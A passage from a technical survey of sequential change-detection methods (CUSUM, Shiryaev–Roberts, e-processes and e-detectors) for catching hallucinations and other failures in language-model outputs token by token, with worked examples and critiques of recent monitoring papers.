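where $f_0$ is the distribution of healthy scores and $f_1$ that of failing ones. In the example it simplifies to $\ell(s) = s - 0.5$. A score of 2 adds 1.5 nats of evidence for a failure, since it is 4.5 times as probable in failing text. Each increment has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −0.5 before the onset and +0.5 after it.

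Because the tokens are independent, the evidence in a whole passage is the sum

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell(s_i).$$

The sum is the right statistic if the output is either healthy throughout or failing from its first token. A threshold of 3 limits the probability of a false alarm to $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, however long a healthy output runs. If the failure starts at the first token, the sum reaches the threshold after about $3/0.5 = 6$ tokens.

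If the failure begins after 200 healthy tokens, the sum has already fallen to around −100. It must then climb 103 nats at half a nat per token, so the alarm comes about 206 tokens after the onset. Each additional healthy token before the onset adds one token to this delay, and in a 500-token output, a failure that begins past the middle will usually go undetected. The first 200 tokens are good evidence that the failure had not begun by then, but they have no bearing on whether it has begun since.

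Page's CUSUM rule solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Y_t), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

where $Y_t$ is the increment at token $t$, here $\ell(s_t)$. Five scores of 0.2, 1.4, −0.6, 1.9 and 1.1 give increments of −0.3, 0.9, −1.1, 1.4 and 0.6. The CUSUM values are then 0, 0.9, 0, 1.4 and 2.0, while the plain sum ends at 1.5. Over a long healthy passage, the plain sum sinks indefinitely, but CUSUM stays near zero and can respond as soon as the scores rise.

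$W_t$ also equals the largest total from starting the sum at any earlier token, or zero if every such total is negative. It therefore measures the evidence for a failure that began at the most plausible position. The best estimate of the onset is the token after the last zero, which is the fourth token in the short example. The monitor doesn't have to try each starting point separately, because it can compute $W_t$ from just the previous value and the new score.

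CUSUM also works with scores that are not likelihood ratios if the operator subtracts a reference value $k$, so that $Y_t = s_t - k$. The mean increment must be negative in healthy text and positive after the onset. Itkin puts $k$ halfway between the mean healthy score and the mean hallucinated score. If $k$ is too low, the sum climbs on healthy text, and the alarm eventually goes off even when nothing has gone wrong. If $k$ is too high, the sum keeps returning to zero during the failure. The centred log-probability cannot be used this way because its mean is zero in sampled text, whether the text is sound or false.

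### How the threshold sets the run length and the delay

The run length depends on a constant $\omega$, the positive number for which

$$\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{\omega Y}\right] = 1,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over healthy tokens. For normally distributed increments with healthy mean $-m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the left side is $\exp(-m\omega + \sigma^2\omega^2/2)$, so $\omega = 2m/\sigma^2$. The example has $m = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, which gives $\omega = 1$. A true log-likelihood ratio always has $\omega = 1$, because the healthy average of $f_1/f_0$ is the total probability under $f_1$.

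On healthy text, CUSUM makes a series of attempts to reach the threshold $h$. Each attempt starts at zero and ends when the sum either falls back to zero or reaches $h$. Let $S$ be the sum within one attempt. Each token multiplies $e^{\omega S}$ by $e^{\omega Y}$, which has a healthy mean of one, so the expected value of $e^{\omega S}$ stays at its starting value of one. If an attempt reaches $h$ with probability $q$, the successful attempts alone contribute at least $q\,e^{\omega h}$ to that expected value. Hence $q \le e^{-\omega h}$. The monitor needs at least $e^{\omega h}$ attempts on average before a false alarm, and each attempt takes at least one token, so

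$$A \ge e^{\omega h}.$$

The same argument, applied to the plain sum, gives the 5% limit for a threshold of 3. It also underlies e-processes, which are statistics whose false-alarm limit holds at every length.

The delay follows from Wald's identity, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, use for this purpose. For independent increments, the expected value of a sum when it stops equals the mean increment times the expected number of steps. After the onset the sum climbs steadily and seldom returns to zero, and when it stops it is close to $h$. Writing $\mathbb{E}_1$ for the average over failing tokens, we get

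$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{h}{\mathbb{E}_1[Y]} \approx \frac{\ln A}{\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]}.$$

For a run length of 9,750, the example needs $h = \ln 9{,}750 \approx 9.2$, and the mean delay is $9.2/0.5 \approx 18$ tokens, compared with 300 for the single-score rule.

Because the run length grows exponentially with the threshold, fewer false alarms cost little. Cutting the share of interrupted outputs from 5% to 1% raises $h$ by 1.6 and the delay by about 3 tokens. A weaker signal costs far more. For normal increments whose means are $-m$ and $+m$, the delay is

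$$\frac{\sigma^2 \ln A}{2m^2},$$

so halving the distance between healthy and failing scores makes the delay four times as long, about 73 tokens. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, as Itkin points out, because $\omega$ falls by the same factor as the mean increment rises. Recalibrating a monitor's confidence by rescaling its scores therefore cannot make its alarms faster.

### What overshoot changes

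The sum usually jumps past the threshold $h$ instead of landing exactly on it, and the excess is called the overshoot. When the increments are positive, Veeravalli and Banerjee compare this to waiting for a bus, where the increments are the gaps between buses and the overshoot is the wait of someone who arrives at time $h$. That person is more likely to arrive during a long gap, so rare large increments raise the average overshoot disproportionately. Scores with sudden spikes, such as surprisal, are especially prone to large overshoots.

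Overshoot makes false alarms rarer than $e^{\omega h}$ implies, because a healthy sum has to reach a level above $h$. David Siegmund's approximation accounts for it by adding 1.166 to the threshold. With increments of standard deviation 1 and mean $\Delta$, the average number of tokens until an alarm is

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

Setting $\Delta = -0.5$ gives the run length to a false alarm, and setting $\Delta = +0.5$ gives the time to detect a failure that starts at the first token. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses this approximation because it is simple. The table applies it to the example. The detection times in the table include the onset token, so they are one greater than the alarm position minus the onset.

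| | First-order formula | Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length at $h = 9.2$ | 9,750 | 62,500 |
| Healthy 500-token outputs interrupted at $h = 9.2$ | 5% | 0.8% |
| Mean tokens to detection at $h = 9.2$ | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| Threshold for a run length of 9,750 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Mean tokens to detection at that threshold | 18.4 | 15.0 |

In this example, an operator who used the simple formula would get about a sixth of the intended false alarms but wait three or four tokens longer than necessary. Itkin writes the run length as $e^{\omega h}$ times a factor that approaches one as $h$ grows, but here the factor approaches about 6.4. Overshoot contributes a factor of about 3.2, and the remaining factor of two comes from how long the attempts last. The delay is less affected because it depends on the logarithm of the run length.

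Siegmund's value of 1.166 applies to normally distributed increments. For other distributions, *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) describes an approximation based on the limiting behaviour of the overshoot, which it calls extremely accurate, but calculating the constant takes a lot of numerical computation.

### How much alarm times vary

A mean delay of 18 tokens can hide a wide range. If we replace the sum by a continuous random path with mean increment $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ per token, the time it first reaches $h$ has an inverse Gaussian distribution. Its density, given by Lee (2026), in *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels*, for particles carried towards a wall, is

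$$f(t) = \frac{h}{\sigma\, t\sqrt{2\pi t}}\; e^{-(h-\mu t)^2/(2\sigma^2 t)}.$$

The mean delay is $h/\mu$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{h\sigma^2/\mu^3}$. With $h = 9.2$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean is about 18 tokens and the standard deviation is nearly 9. The distribution has a long right tail, with the most likely alarm time around 13 tokens after the onset and about 90% of alarms between 8 and 35 tokens after it. An operator who needs to stop the output within 20 tokens therefore can't rely on a mean delay of 18.

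The time until a false alarm is nearly exponentially distributed, so its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Even when the average run length is 9,750 tokens, some false alarms come within the first hundred.

The inverse Gaussian formula leaves out the jumps between tokens and the resets at zero. It also assumes that the failure affects every token equally. If the signal is strong at the first wrong token and then fades, the mean increment changes and the formula no longer applies. *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models* (Liu, Fengler and colleagues, 2025) handles varying increments by dividing time into short stages, using exact results within each stage and combining them numerically. The paper applies this method to human decision-making, where the evidence for a choice can change as a person's gaze moves between the options. The same calculation could describe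 a text monitor if someone had measured how the monitor's score changes after a failure begins.

### Lorden's lower bound

No rule can make both false alarms and delays arbitrarily small. Lorden measured delay in the worst case, over every possible onset and every possible sequence of scores before it. For any rule whose average run length to false alarm is at least $A$, this worst-case delay satisfies

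$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln A}{D}\,(1 + o(1)) \quad\text{as } A \to \infty, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}\right].$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence in nats that one failing token provides. A rule needs about $\ln A$ nats to keep false alarms to the required rate, which takes about $\ln A / D$ failing tokens. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches the bound as $A$ grows, and George Moustakides and Ya'acov Ritov later proved that it is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion.

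Lorden's worst case may seem too pessimistic. Pollak's alternative considers the worst onset but not the worst history. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) interprets Lorden's criterion as applying when the probability of a change can depend on the observations so far, and Pollak's as applying when it cannot. Generated text seems closer to Lorden's case, because a model is more likely to make an error after some passages than after others, and the monitor's scores may reflect the same difficulties. Both criteria give the same delay for CUSUM, because its worst case is a sum of zero when the failure begins.

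In the example $D$ is 0.5, so the leading term of the bound, $\ln(9{,}750)/0.5$, is again 18.4 tokens. CUSUM's mean detection time in the table is only 15 tokens at the same run length. It can be lower because the bound is exact only in the limit, and the $o(1)$ correction may not be small at ordinary run lengths. The gap is proportionally larger at a run length of 100, where the leading term is 9.2 tokens and the detection time is about 6. Estimates of the bound on real text often ignore this correction, so they are more useful as rough guides than as strict minimums.

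The classical form of the bound assumes that scores are independent and follow one known distribution before the onset and another after it. No other score can do better than the log-likelihood ratio. Itkin proves that a score's rate of useful evidence, $\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$, is at most $D$, and equals $D$ only if the score is that ratio, rescaled and shifted.

In practice the failing distribution is rarely known. Suppose the operator designs CUSUM for a shift of 1, but an actual failure raises the mean by only 0.6. With the threshold at 7.3, the mean detection time grows from 15 tokens to about 44. Wang and Xie describe several remedies, including running several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different failure. Another is the generalised likelihood ratio rule, which looks for both the most plausible onset and the most plausible failing distribution:

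$$G_t = \max_{k \le t}\;\sup_\theta \sum_{i=k}^{t}\log\frac{f_\theta(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)}.$$

It adapts to the strength of the failure, but usually has no simple recursion, so the monitor must search again at every token or limit the search to a recent window.

The theory also assumes that the change is permanent. Itkin found that hallucinated passages in the RAGTruth data last about 11 tokens on average, and considered that long enough for the theory to apply. The example suggests that this is too short when the signal is weak. If the lengths follow the distribution Itkin fitted, only about a fifth of passages last at least 18 tokens, the mean delay at $h = 9.2$. Most would end before a typical alarm, and the sum would then start to fall.

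### The probability that the failure has begun

Albert Shiryaev's rule calculates the probability $p_t$ that the onset has already occurred. It needs a prior assumption about when failures begin, normally that a healthy passage has the same probability $\rho$ of failing at each token. The update has two steps:

$$\tilde p_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\rho, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_t L}{\tilde p_t L + 1 - \tilde p_t},$$

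where $L = f_1(s_{t+1})/f_0(s_{t+1})$. The first step allows for an onset at the new token, and the second applies Bayes' rule to its score. If $p_t = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the first step gives 0.208. A score of 2 then raises the probability to 0.54, while a score of 0 lowers it to 0.14.

If the assumptions are correct, an alarm at $p_t \ge 0.9$ has at most a 10% chance of coming before the onset. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the same healthy and failing distributions as the example, with $\rho = 0.01$. At a threshold of 0.9, 5.9% of alarms were false and the average delay was 8.9 tokens. At 0.99, 0.56% were false and the average delay was 13.9 tokens. False alarms were rarer than the guaranteed limits because $p_t$ overshot the threshold.

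These percentages are averages over runs in which a failure always begins eventually, after 100 tokens on average, so they are not false-alarm rates per healthy output. Many outputs never fail, including 1,757 of the 2,700 in Itkin's test set. A wrong prior can also cause an alarm without evidence. If every score were uninformative, $p_t$ would still rise towards one, and with $\rho = 0.01$ it would pass 0.9 at about token 230. Itkin estimated a lower $\rho$ from the training data, 0.0044 per token. An operator could add a probability that the failure never begins, but would then need to estimate it for each kind of prompt.

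When its prior is correct, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm. A version without a prior, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, results from letting $\rho$ approach zero:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,L_t, \qquad R_0 = 0,$$

where $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio at token $t$. CUSUM uses the single most plausible onset, whereas $R_t$ adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets. On healthy text, the expected value of $R_t$ rises by exactly one per token, so a threshold of $B$ guarantees an average run length of at least $B$. The actual run length is about $B/\xi$, where $\xi$ is an overshoot constant between 0 and 1. This approximation remains accurate even for run lengths in the tens, according to *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013).

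### When neighbouring tokens are dependent

Scores from neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, because the tokens belong to the same phrase and many scores use overlapping windows of text. A chance rise in the score therefore lasts for several tokens, and the monitor repeatedly counts nearly the same evidence.

Suppose each increment in the example has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further token. The variance of a long sum is then three times as large as for independent tokens, and $\omega$ falls from 1 to 1/3. To keep the first-order run length at 9,750, the operator must raise the threshold from 9.2 to about 27.6, which increases the mean delay from 18 tokens to 55. Keeping the old threshold would hold the delay at about 18 tokens but produce many more false alarms.

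Rules that count flagged tokens are just as vulnerable. If each healthy token has an independent 10% chance of being flagged, four flags in a row occur about once every 10,000 healthy tokens. If the overall share stays at 10% but a flagged token is followed by another 90% of the time, a run of four occurs about once every 140.

Tokens in one output also share a topic and a style, which can shift all their scores together. On a difficult but healthy answer, the mean increment might be −0.1 instead of −0.5. With a threshold of 7.3, Siegmund's approximation then gives a run length of about 140 tokens, so the monitor would interrupt nearly every such output of 500 tokens. This problem could go unnoticed if the false-alarm rate is averaged across all prompts.

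In principle, CUSUM can allow for dependence. Xie and colleagues give a version that replaces each likelihood ratio with a conditional one:

$$Y_t = \log\frac{f_1(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}{f_0(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}.$$

Each term measures only the evidence that the new score adds beyond the earlier ones, and the guarantee $A \ge e^h$ still holds. The two conditional distributions are hard to find. We cannot get them from the model's token probabilities, because the model samples true and false statements from the same distribution. Someone would have to learn from labelled examples how the scores evolve in both healthy and failing text.

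Itkin measured the effect of dependence on a real hallucination monitor, whose score came from a recurrent network. On healthy text, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94. Treating them as independent gave $\omega = 0.95$ and a predicted delay of 5.9 tokens at a run length of 100. Estimating $\omega$ from the run lengths observed at different thresholds gave $\omega = 0.044$ and a predicted delay of 126 tokens. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens.

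Itkin attributes the second discrepancy to the score's values staying correlated over about 22 tokens, so the monitor detects a failure before the long-run behaviour behind the formula can set in. Selection probably contributes too, because the average of 11.5 covers only the 24% of onsets that the monitor detected. Outputs averaged about 120 tokens, so a delay of 126 tokens would nearly always run past the end of the output and count as a miss.

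## Guarantees that hold however long the output runs

The run-length formulas for CUSUM depend on a model of healthy scores, and they can be far off when that model is wrong, as with Itkin's correlated scores. Another family of rules requires only an upper limit on the average healthy score, given the text so far. If that limit is correct, the rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the output runs.

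### Checking a test after every token

An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at the data. Suppose healthy scores are independent and normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After $t$ tokens with average score $\bar a_t$, the z-test computes

$$z_t = \frac{\sqrt t\,(\bar a_t - \mu)}{\sigma}$$

and raises an alarm if $|z_t| > 1.96$. At any one token chosen in advance, this happens on 5% of healthy outputs.

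A monitor that repeats the test after every token can raise a false alarm each time. Successive values of $z_t$ share most of their data, so the total risk is less than the sum of the risks at each token, but it still grows. The repeated test interrupts about 14% of healthy outputs by the fifth token, 25% by the twentieth, 37% by the hundredth and nearly half by the five-hundredth. Raising the threshold only delays false alarms, because the peaks of $|z_t|$ keep rising, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln\ln t}$, and a long enough healthy output will cross any fixed level.

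If no output exceeds 500 tokens, the operator could divide the 5% false-alarm probability by 500 and use a threshold of 3.89. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it ignores how heavily the 500 tests overlap.

### Betting against healthy output

Let $a_t$ be a score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher during a failure, and suppose that in healthy output

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid \text{past}] \le \mu_0$$

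at every token. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each token that the score will exceed $\mu_0$. Ettifouri and colleagues use this construction for their repetition score. After $t$ tokens the gambler has

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda(a_i-\mu_0)\bigr), \qquad E_0 = 1,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bets. The smallest possible factor is $1-\lambda\mu_0$, so the gambler's wealth can't become negative as long as $\lambda$ is between 0 and $1/\mu_0$.

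Once the earlier tokens are fixed, $E_{t-1}$ is a known number, and only $a_t$ is random:

$$\mathbb{E}[E_t\mid\text{past}] = E_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda(\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid\text{past}]-\mu_0)\bigr) \le E_{t-1}.$$

A supermartingale is a process whose next value is, on average, no higher than its present one. This supermartingale starts at one and is never negative, so its expected value is at most one at every stopping time, which makes it an e-process. The proof doesn't assume that scores are independent or identically distributed.

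The alarm level follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Let $\tau$ be the first token at which $E_t \ge 1/\alpha$, and freeze the gambler's wealth at that token or at token $n$, whichever comes first. The expected frozen wealth is at most one. On outputs with an alarm by token $n$ it is at least $1/\alpha$, and on the others it is at least zero. Therefore

$$1 \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\tau\le n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau\le n)\le\alpha.$$

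Because $n$ was arbitrary, the limit applies to the whole output, however long it is. For a 5% limit, the monitor raises an alarm when $E_t$ reaches 20.

In an invented run with $\mu_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 2$, each factor is $0.6 + 2a_t$, and the failure begins at token 5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $a_t$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
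| Factor | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| $E_t$ | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 2.76 | 4.98 | 10.95 | 21.90 |

The alarm comes at token 9, a delay of four tokens. With $\lambda = 0.5$, wealth would grow by only about 27% per failing token and take about 13 such tokens to reach 20. With $\lambda = 5$, the largest allowed value, each factor is $5a_t$, so the score of zero at token 3 would have reduced the gambler's wealth to zero for the rest of the output. A monitor can learn how much to bet as the output runs, provided each bet depends only on earlier scores, because the proof treats $\lambda$ as known before $a_t$ arrives.

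### The z-test and the e-process on the same streams

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared these approaches on a related problem. Companies often use one language model to judge another's outputs, and an unannounced update to the judge can look like a change in the quality of those outputs. Li mixed a fixed set of human-rated items into each stream, had the current judge score them again, and monitored the gap between its scores and the human ratings. Each condition had 60 streams of 1,200 positions, with a human-rated item at every fifth position. In the streams with a change, the change came at position 300.

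The z-test used a rolling window and a 5% level, and was repeated at each new observation. The e-process limited the probability of a false alarm to 10% over the whole stream. Li set the threshold for Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, on 60 separate streams without a change, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate. The last two columns show results when the judge received a stricter scoring prompt. They give the share of streams with an alarm after the change, then the median delay in stream positions.

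| Method | False alarms, assistant answers | False alarms, summaries | Stricter judge, assistant answers | Stricter judge, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% | 73%, 138 | 83%, 72 |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97%, 370 | 100%, 205 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 65%, 530 | 100%, 248 |

On the assistant answers, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms came before the judge had changed, which makes the test look faster than it is. It eventually raised an alarm on every stream with a change and on most streams without one, so its alarms are weak evidence of a change. The e-process took longer but stayed well within its false-alarm limit, although its 3% rate is based on only two false alarms in 60 streams. Page–Hinkley also controlled false alarms but was worse at detecting small changes. When a newer and slightly more lenient model replaced the judge, Page–Hinkley detected the change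 in 8% of the assistant-answer streams, compared with 97% for the e-process.

Li's setting suits an e-process unusually well because each human-rated item is drawn at random from a fixed set. As long as the judge stays the same, the expected gap equals its known baseline regardless of earlier draws, a condition no one can arrange for the tokens of an answer.

### What counts as healthy

In generated text, it is hard to find a $\mu_0$ that bounds the average next score after every healthy beginning. Ettifouri and colleagues pooled the scores of all tokens in healthy outputs and set $\mu_0$ at the 90th percentile, 0.41. They note that this doesn't guarantee the bound, because the average score after some passages can still be higher. Suppose a sound derivation keeps reusing its notation, which holds the score at 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each such token multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.095,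 so the wealth grows about twentyfold in 33 tokens. The false-alarm rate of their deployed monitor, which also uses resets, stayed above the nominal 5%.

One remedy is to let $\mu_0$ depend on the text so far, for example by setting a higher limit inside code or lists. The proof still works if the monitor fixes the limit before it reads the next score. The operator then needs more data to justify a limit for each kind of passage, but separate limits are probably more realistic than one limit for everything.

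*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) extends this idea from a limit on the mean to a set of allowed distributions. After each history, the operator lists the distributions that the next observation could have under normal operation. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most one under every distribution in the set, and the alarm again comes when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. In the paper's example, an agent that tries to step right should succeed with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 for a success and by 0.4 for a failure is fair, because its expected value is at most $0.85\times1.1 + 0.15\times0.4 = 0.995$. If the true probability is 0.95, log wealth grows by about 0.045 nats per step on average, and wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

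For some nulls (the assumptions about healthy behaviour being tested), no betting strategy can detect a departure, although a more general e-process can. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the null consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. In that case, for any monitor that meets the false-alarm limit, some betting monitor also meets it and never raises its alarm later. An operator who can describe healthy behaviour in this form can therefore consider only betting monitors without delaying detection.

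Describing healthy text this way is harder than describing a moving agent. The sets would have to describe a score that responds to the failure, such as the output of a probe. A monitor that used sets of distributions close to the model's own next-token probabilities would miss false statements, for the same reason that the centred log-probability does.

### A ratio of verifier scores

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid choosing $\mu_0$ by learning from examples what success and failure look like. Their method monitors agents and step-by-step solutions. A second model, the verifier, gives a score after each step, and the monitor must decide whether the final answer will be wrong. The null is that the trajectory will succeed. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of score sequences in successful trajectories and $p_0$ the distribution in unsuccessful ones. The statistic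 is their ratio,

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)}, \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

To find the average next value in a successful trajectory, weight each possible score $s$ by its probability under $p_1$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[M_t\mid\text{past}] = M_{t-1}\int \frac{p_0(s\mid\text{past})}{p_1(s\mid\text{past})}\,p_1(s\mid\text{past})\,ds = M_{t-1}.$$

The ratio is therefore a martingale with mean one, and raising an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$ has the same guarantee as before. The ratio also accounts for any dependence between scores, since both distributions describe whole sequences. In unsuccessful trajectories, its logarithm grows on average at least as fast as that of any other e-process.

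The exact ratio can also detect failures that begin late. The distribution $p_0$ includes trajectories that went wrong at different steps, some at the first and others at the tenth. If failing trajectories resemble successful ones until the onset, $M_t$ is a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for every possible onset, so a long run of normal steps at the start can't outweigh later evidence of failure as it does in a plain sum.

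Success here depends only on the final answer. If the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, an alarm raised at the mistake counts as a false alarm.

Nobody knows $p_0$ and $p_1$, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step. It estimates $g_t$, the probability that the trajectory will succeed given the scores so far. If a share $\pi_1$ of all trajectories succeed, Bayes' rule gives

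$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}.$$

The second fraction is why an alarm can't rely on $g_t$ alone. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with a perfectly calibrated verifier that reports a 0.5% chance of success on 99% of tasks and a 50% chance on the rest. An alarm that fires whenever the reported chance is below 1% flags half of all successful trajectories, even though that threshold seems cautious, because about half of the successes come from the large, unpromising group. For that group the density ratio is only about 2, far below the 100 required for a 1% limit on false alarms.

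The guarantee holds for the exact ratio but can fail for estimated ratios. If the estimated ratio averages 1.5 instead of 1 across successful trajectories at some step, up to 7.5% of those trajectories could exceed 20 at that step alone. Separate classifiers also make different errors at different steps, so successive estimates may not form a supermartingale. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that the version with the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded both its 5% and 10% limits on mathematical solutions by a Mistral model. For this reason, Sadhuka and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on held-out successful trajectories instead.

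### Restarting without losing the proof

The betting product reacts late for the same reason as the plain sum, and the reset that solves this problem for CUSUM breaks the proof. Written for wealth instead of its logarithm, and with $L_t$ for the betting factor at token $t$, the reset rule is

$$C_t = \max(1,\; C_{t-1}L_t).$$

Suppose healthy scores are 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. With $\mu_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 2$ as before, the factors are 0.6 and 1.4, which average exactly one. But the reset raises any value below 1 back to 1, so from $C_{t-1} = 1$ the next value is 1 or 1.4, which average 1.2. As a result, $C_t$ will reach 20, or any other threshold, if the healthy text continues long enough, so Ettifouri and colleagues don't claim Ville's guarantee for the version they deploy.

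Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, restore a guarantee by accounting for every restart. Instead of rescuing one gambler, they bring in a new one at each token, each with one unit of money. The monitor adds up what all of them hold:

$$R_t = (R_{t-1}+1)\,L_t, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with a betting factor in place of the likelihood ratio. No gambler can expect to profit from healthy text, so on average the total is at most the amount they brought in, which is one unit per token. For every stopping time $\tau$,

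$$\mathbb{E}_0[R_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_0[\tau],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is again the average over healthy output. A nonnegative statistic with this property is an e-detector. If the alarm comes when $R_t$ reaches $A$, the total at that moment is at least $A$, so the average number of healthy tokens before a false alarm must also be at least $A$.

For the nine scores in the earlier run, $R_t$ is 2.9 just before the onset and 181 at token 9. If the failing scores continued at the same level, $R_t$ would pass 10,000 at about token 15. The gamblers who arrive from the onset onward each start with a full unit, however long the healthy passage before it.

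A CUSUM version keeps only the richest gambler's wealth. That wealth is never larger than the sum, so the same threshold gives the same guarantee, but the alarm can't come earlier than the sum's and may come much later. In the extreme case where every factor is one, the sum reaches $A$ after $A$ tokens while the CUSUM version stays at one forever. CUSUM can make up for this with a lower threshold, but only if the operator knows enough about healthy scores to calculate one. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum otherwise.

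The e-detector result allows healthy scores to be dependent and to change in distribution as the text continues, and the onset of drift can depend on what the model has already written. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of betting methods, e-detectors provided the first provable control of run length for many problems without a parametric model. E-detectors still require the limit $\mu_0$.

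Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove even that requirement when scores are independent. They compute the sum of restarted e-processes for every possible healthy level and use the smallest sum. If the output has had one level throughout, the sum for that level tends to stay low. After a change, no single level fits both parts of the output, and eventually all the sums grow. A difficult answer with high scores from the start would therefore not cause an alarm merely because it is difficult, but an answer that was wrong from the first token would not cause one either, since it never changes. The proof of a short delay also assumes a long healthy passage before the onset, so that the monitor can learn the output's normal level.

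### Dividing the false-alarm budget between segments

A cheaper way to restart is to cut the output into segments and run a fresh e-process in each. The false-alarm limits of the segments must then add up to the overall limit $\delta$. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, give segment $j$ the share

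$$\delta_j = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2j^2}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\delta_j=\delta,$$

which works for any number of segments because $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \cdots = \pi^2/6$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold rises from 16.4 in the first segment to 411 in the fifth. That sounds severe, but the difference is only 3.2 nats, or about six more tokens at half a nat per token.

The timing of the cuts matters more. In the invented example used for CUSUM, the log-likelihood ratio falls by half a nat per healthy token and rises by half a nat per failing one. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and the output is cut every 100 tokens. If a failure begins halfway through a segment, the evidence has already fallen by 25 nats and can't reach the alarm threshold before the segment ends. The alarm comes in the next segment, about 60 tokens after the onset. Cutting every 20 tokens shortens that delay, but by the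 25th segment the threshold is so high that reaching it takes about 20 failing tokens, the whole length of the segment. An e-detector with the same 5% limit over 500 tokens has a delay of about 18 tokens wherever the failure begins, and it takes almost no extra computation.

Shihab and colleagues use their rule to stop generation once an answer seems complete, so its error is stopping too early. At each token they measure how much more probable the full model makes the chosen token than a deliberately weakened version does, and they call the logarithm of that ratio the information lift, $X_s$. For each bet size $\lambda$ they compute a statistic $M_t$ whose logarithm is

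$$\ln M_t = \sum_{s\le t}\bigl[\lambda X_s-\lambda m_s-\tfrac12\lambda^2 v_s\bigr],$$

where $m_s$ and $v_s$ are running estimates of the mean and variance of the lift.

The budget adds up correctly, but it is doubtful that the statistic inside each segment is a valid e-process. If $m_s$ is 0.1 too low, $\lambda$ is 1 and the variance term is accurate, the statistic can grow by about 10% per token without any evidence of drift. Shihab and colleagues allow for such errors by inflating the variance estimate. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 10% limit, 12.4% of stops were premature without this inflation and 8.3% with the default amount. Keeping premature stops under the limit therefore seems to depend on tuning as much as on the theorem.

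A deeper problem is that the statistic subtracts the expected lift regardless of the text. If the estimates were exact, the statistic would be a supermartingale on every output, complete or incomplete, and by Ville's inequality the rule would stop at most 10% of them. The reported token savings of 22–28% suggest that the rule stops far more often, probably because the estimates lag behind the true means. Shihab and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover factual errors. Between 13.2% and 22.7% of the answers the rule accepted were wrong, and 10.9% were still wrong with a separate correctness check.

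### A limited chance of alarm or a limited frequency

An e-process limits the chance that a healthy output ever causes an alarm, while an e-detector limits how often false alarms occur and will usually raise one eventually on an endless healthy stream. For an output of limited length, only the chance of an alarm before the end matters.

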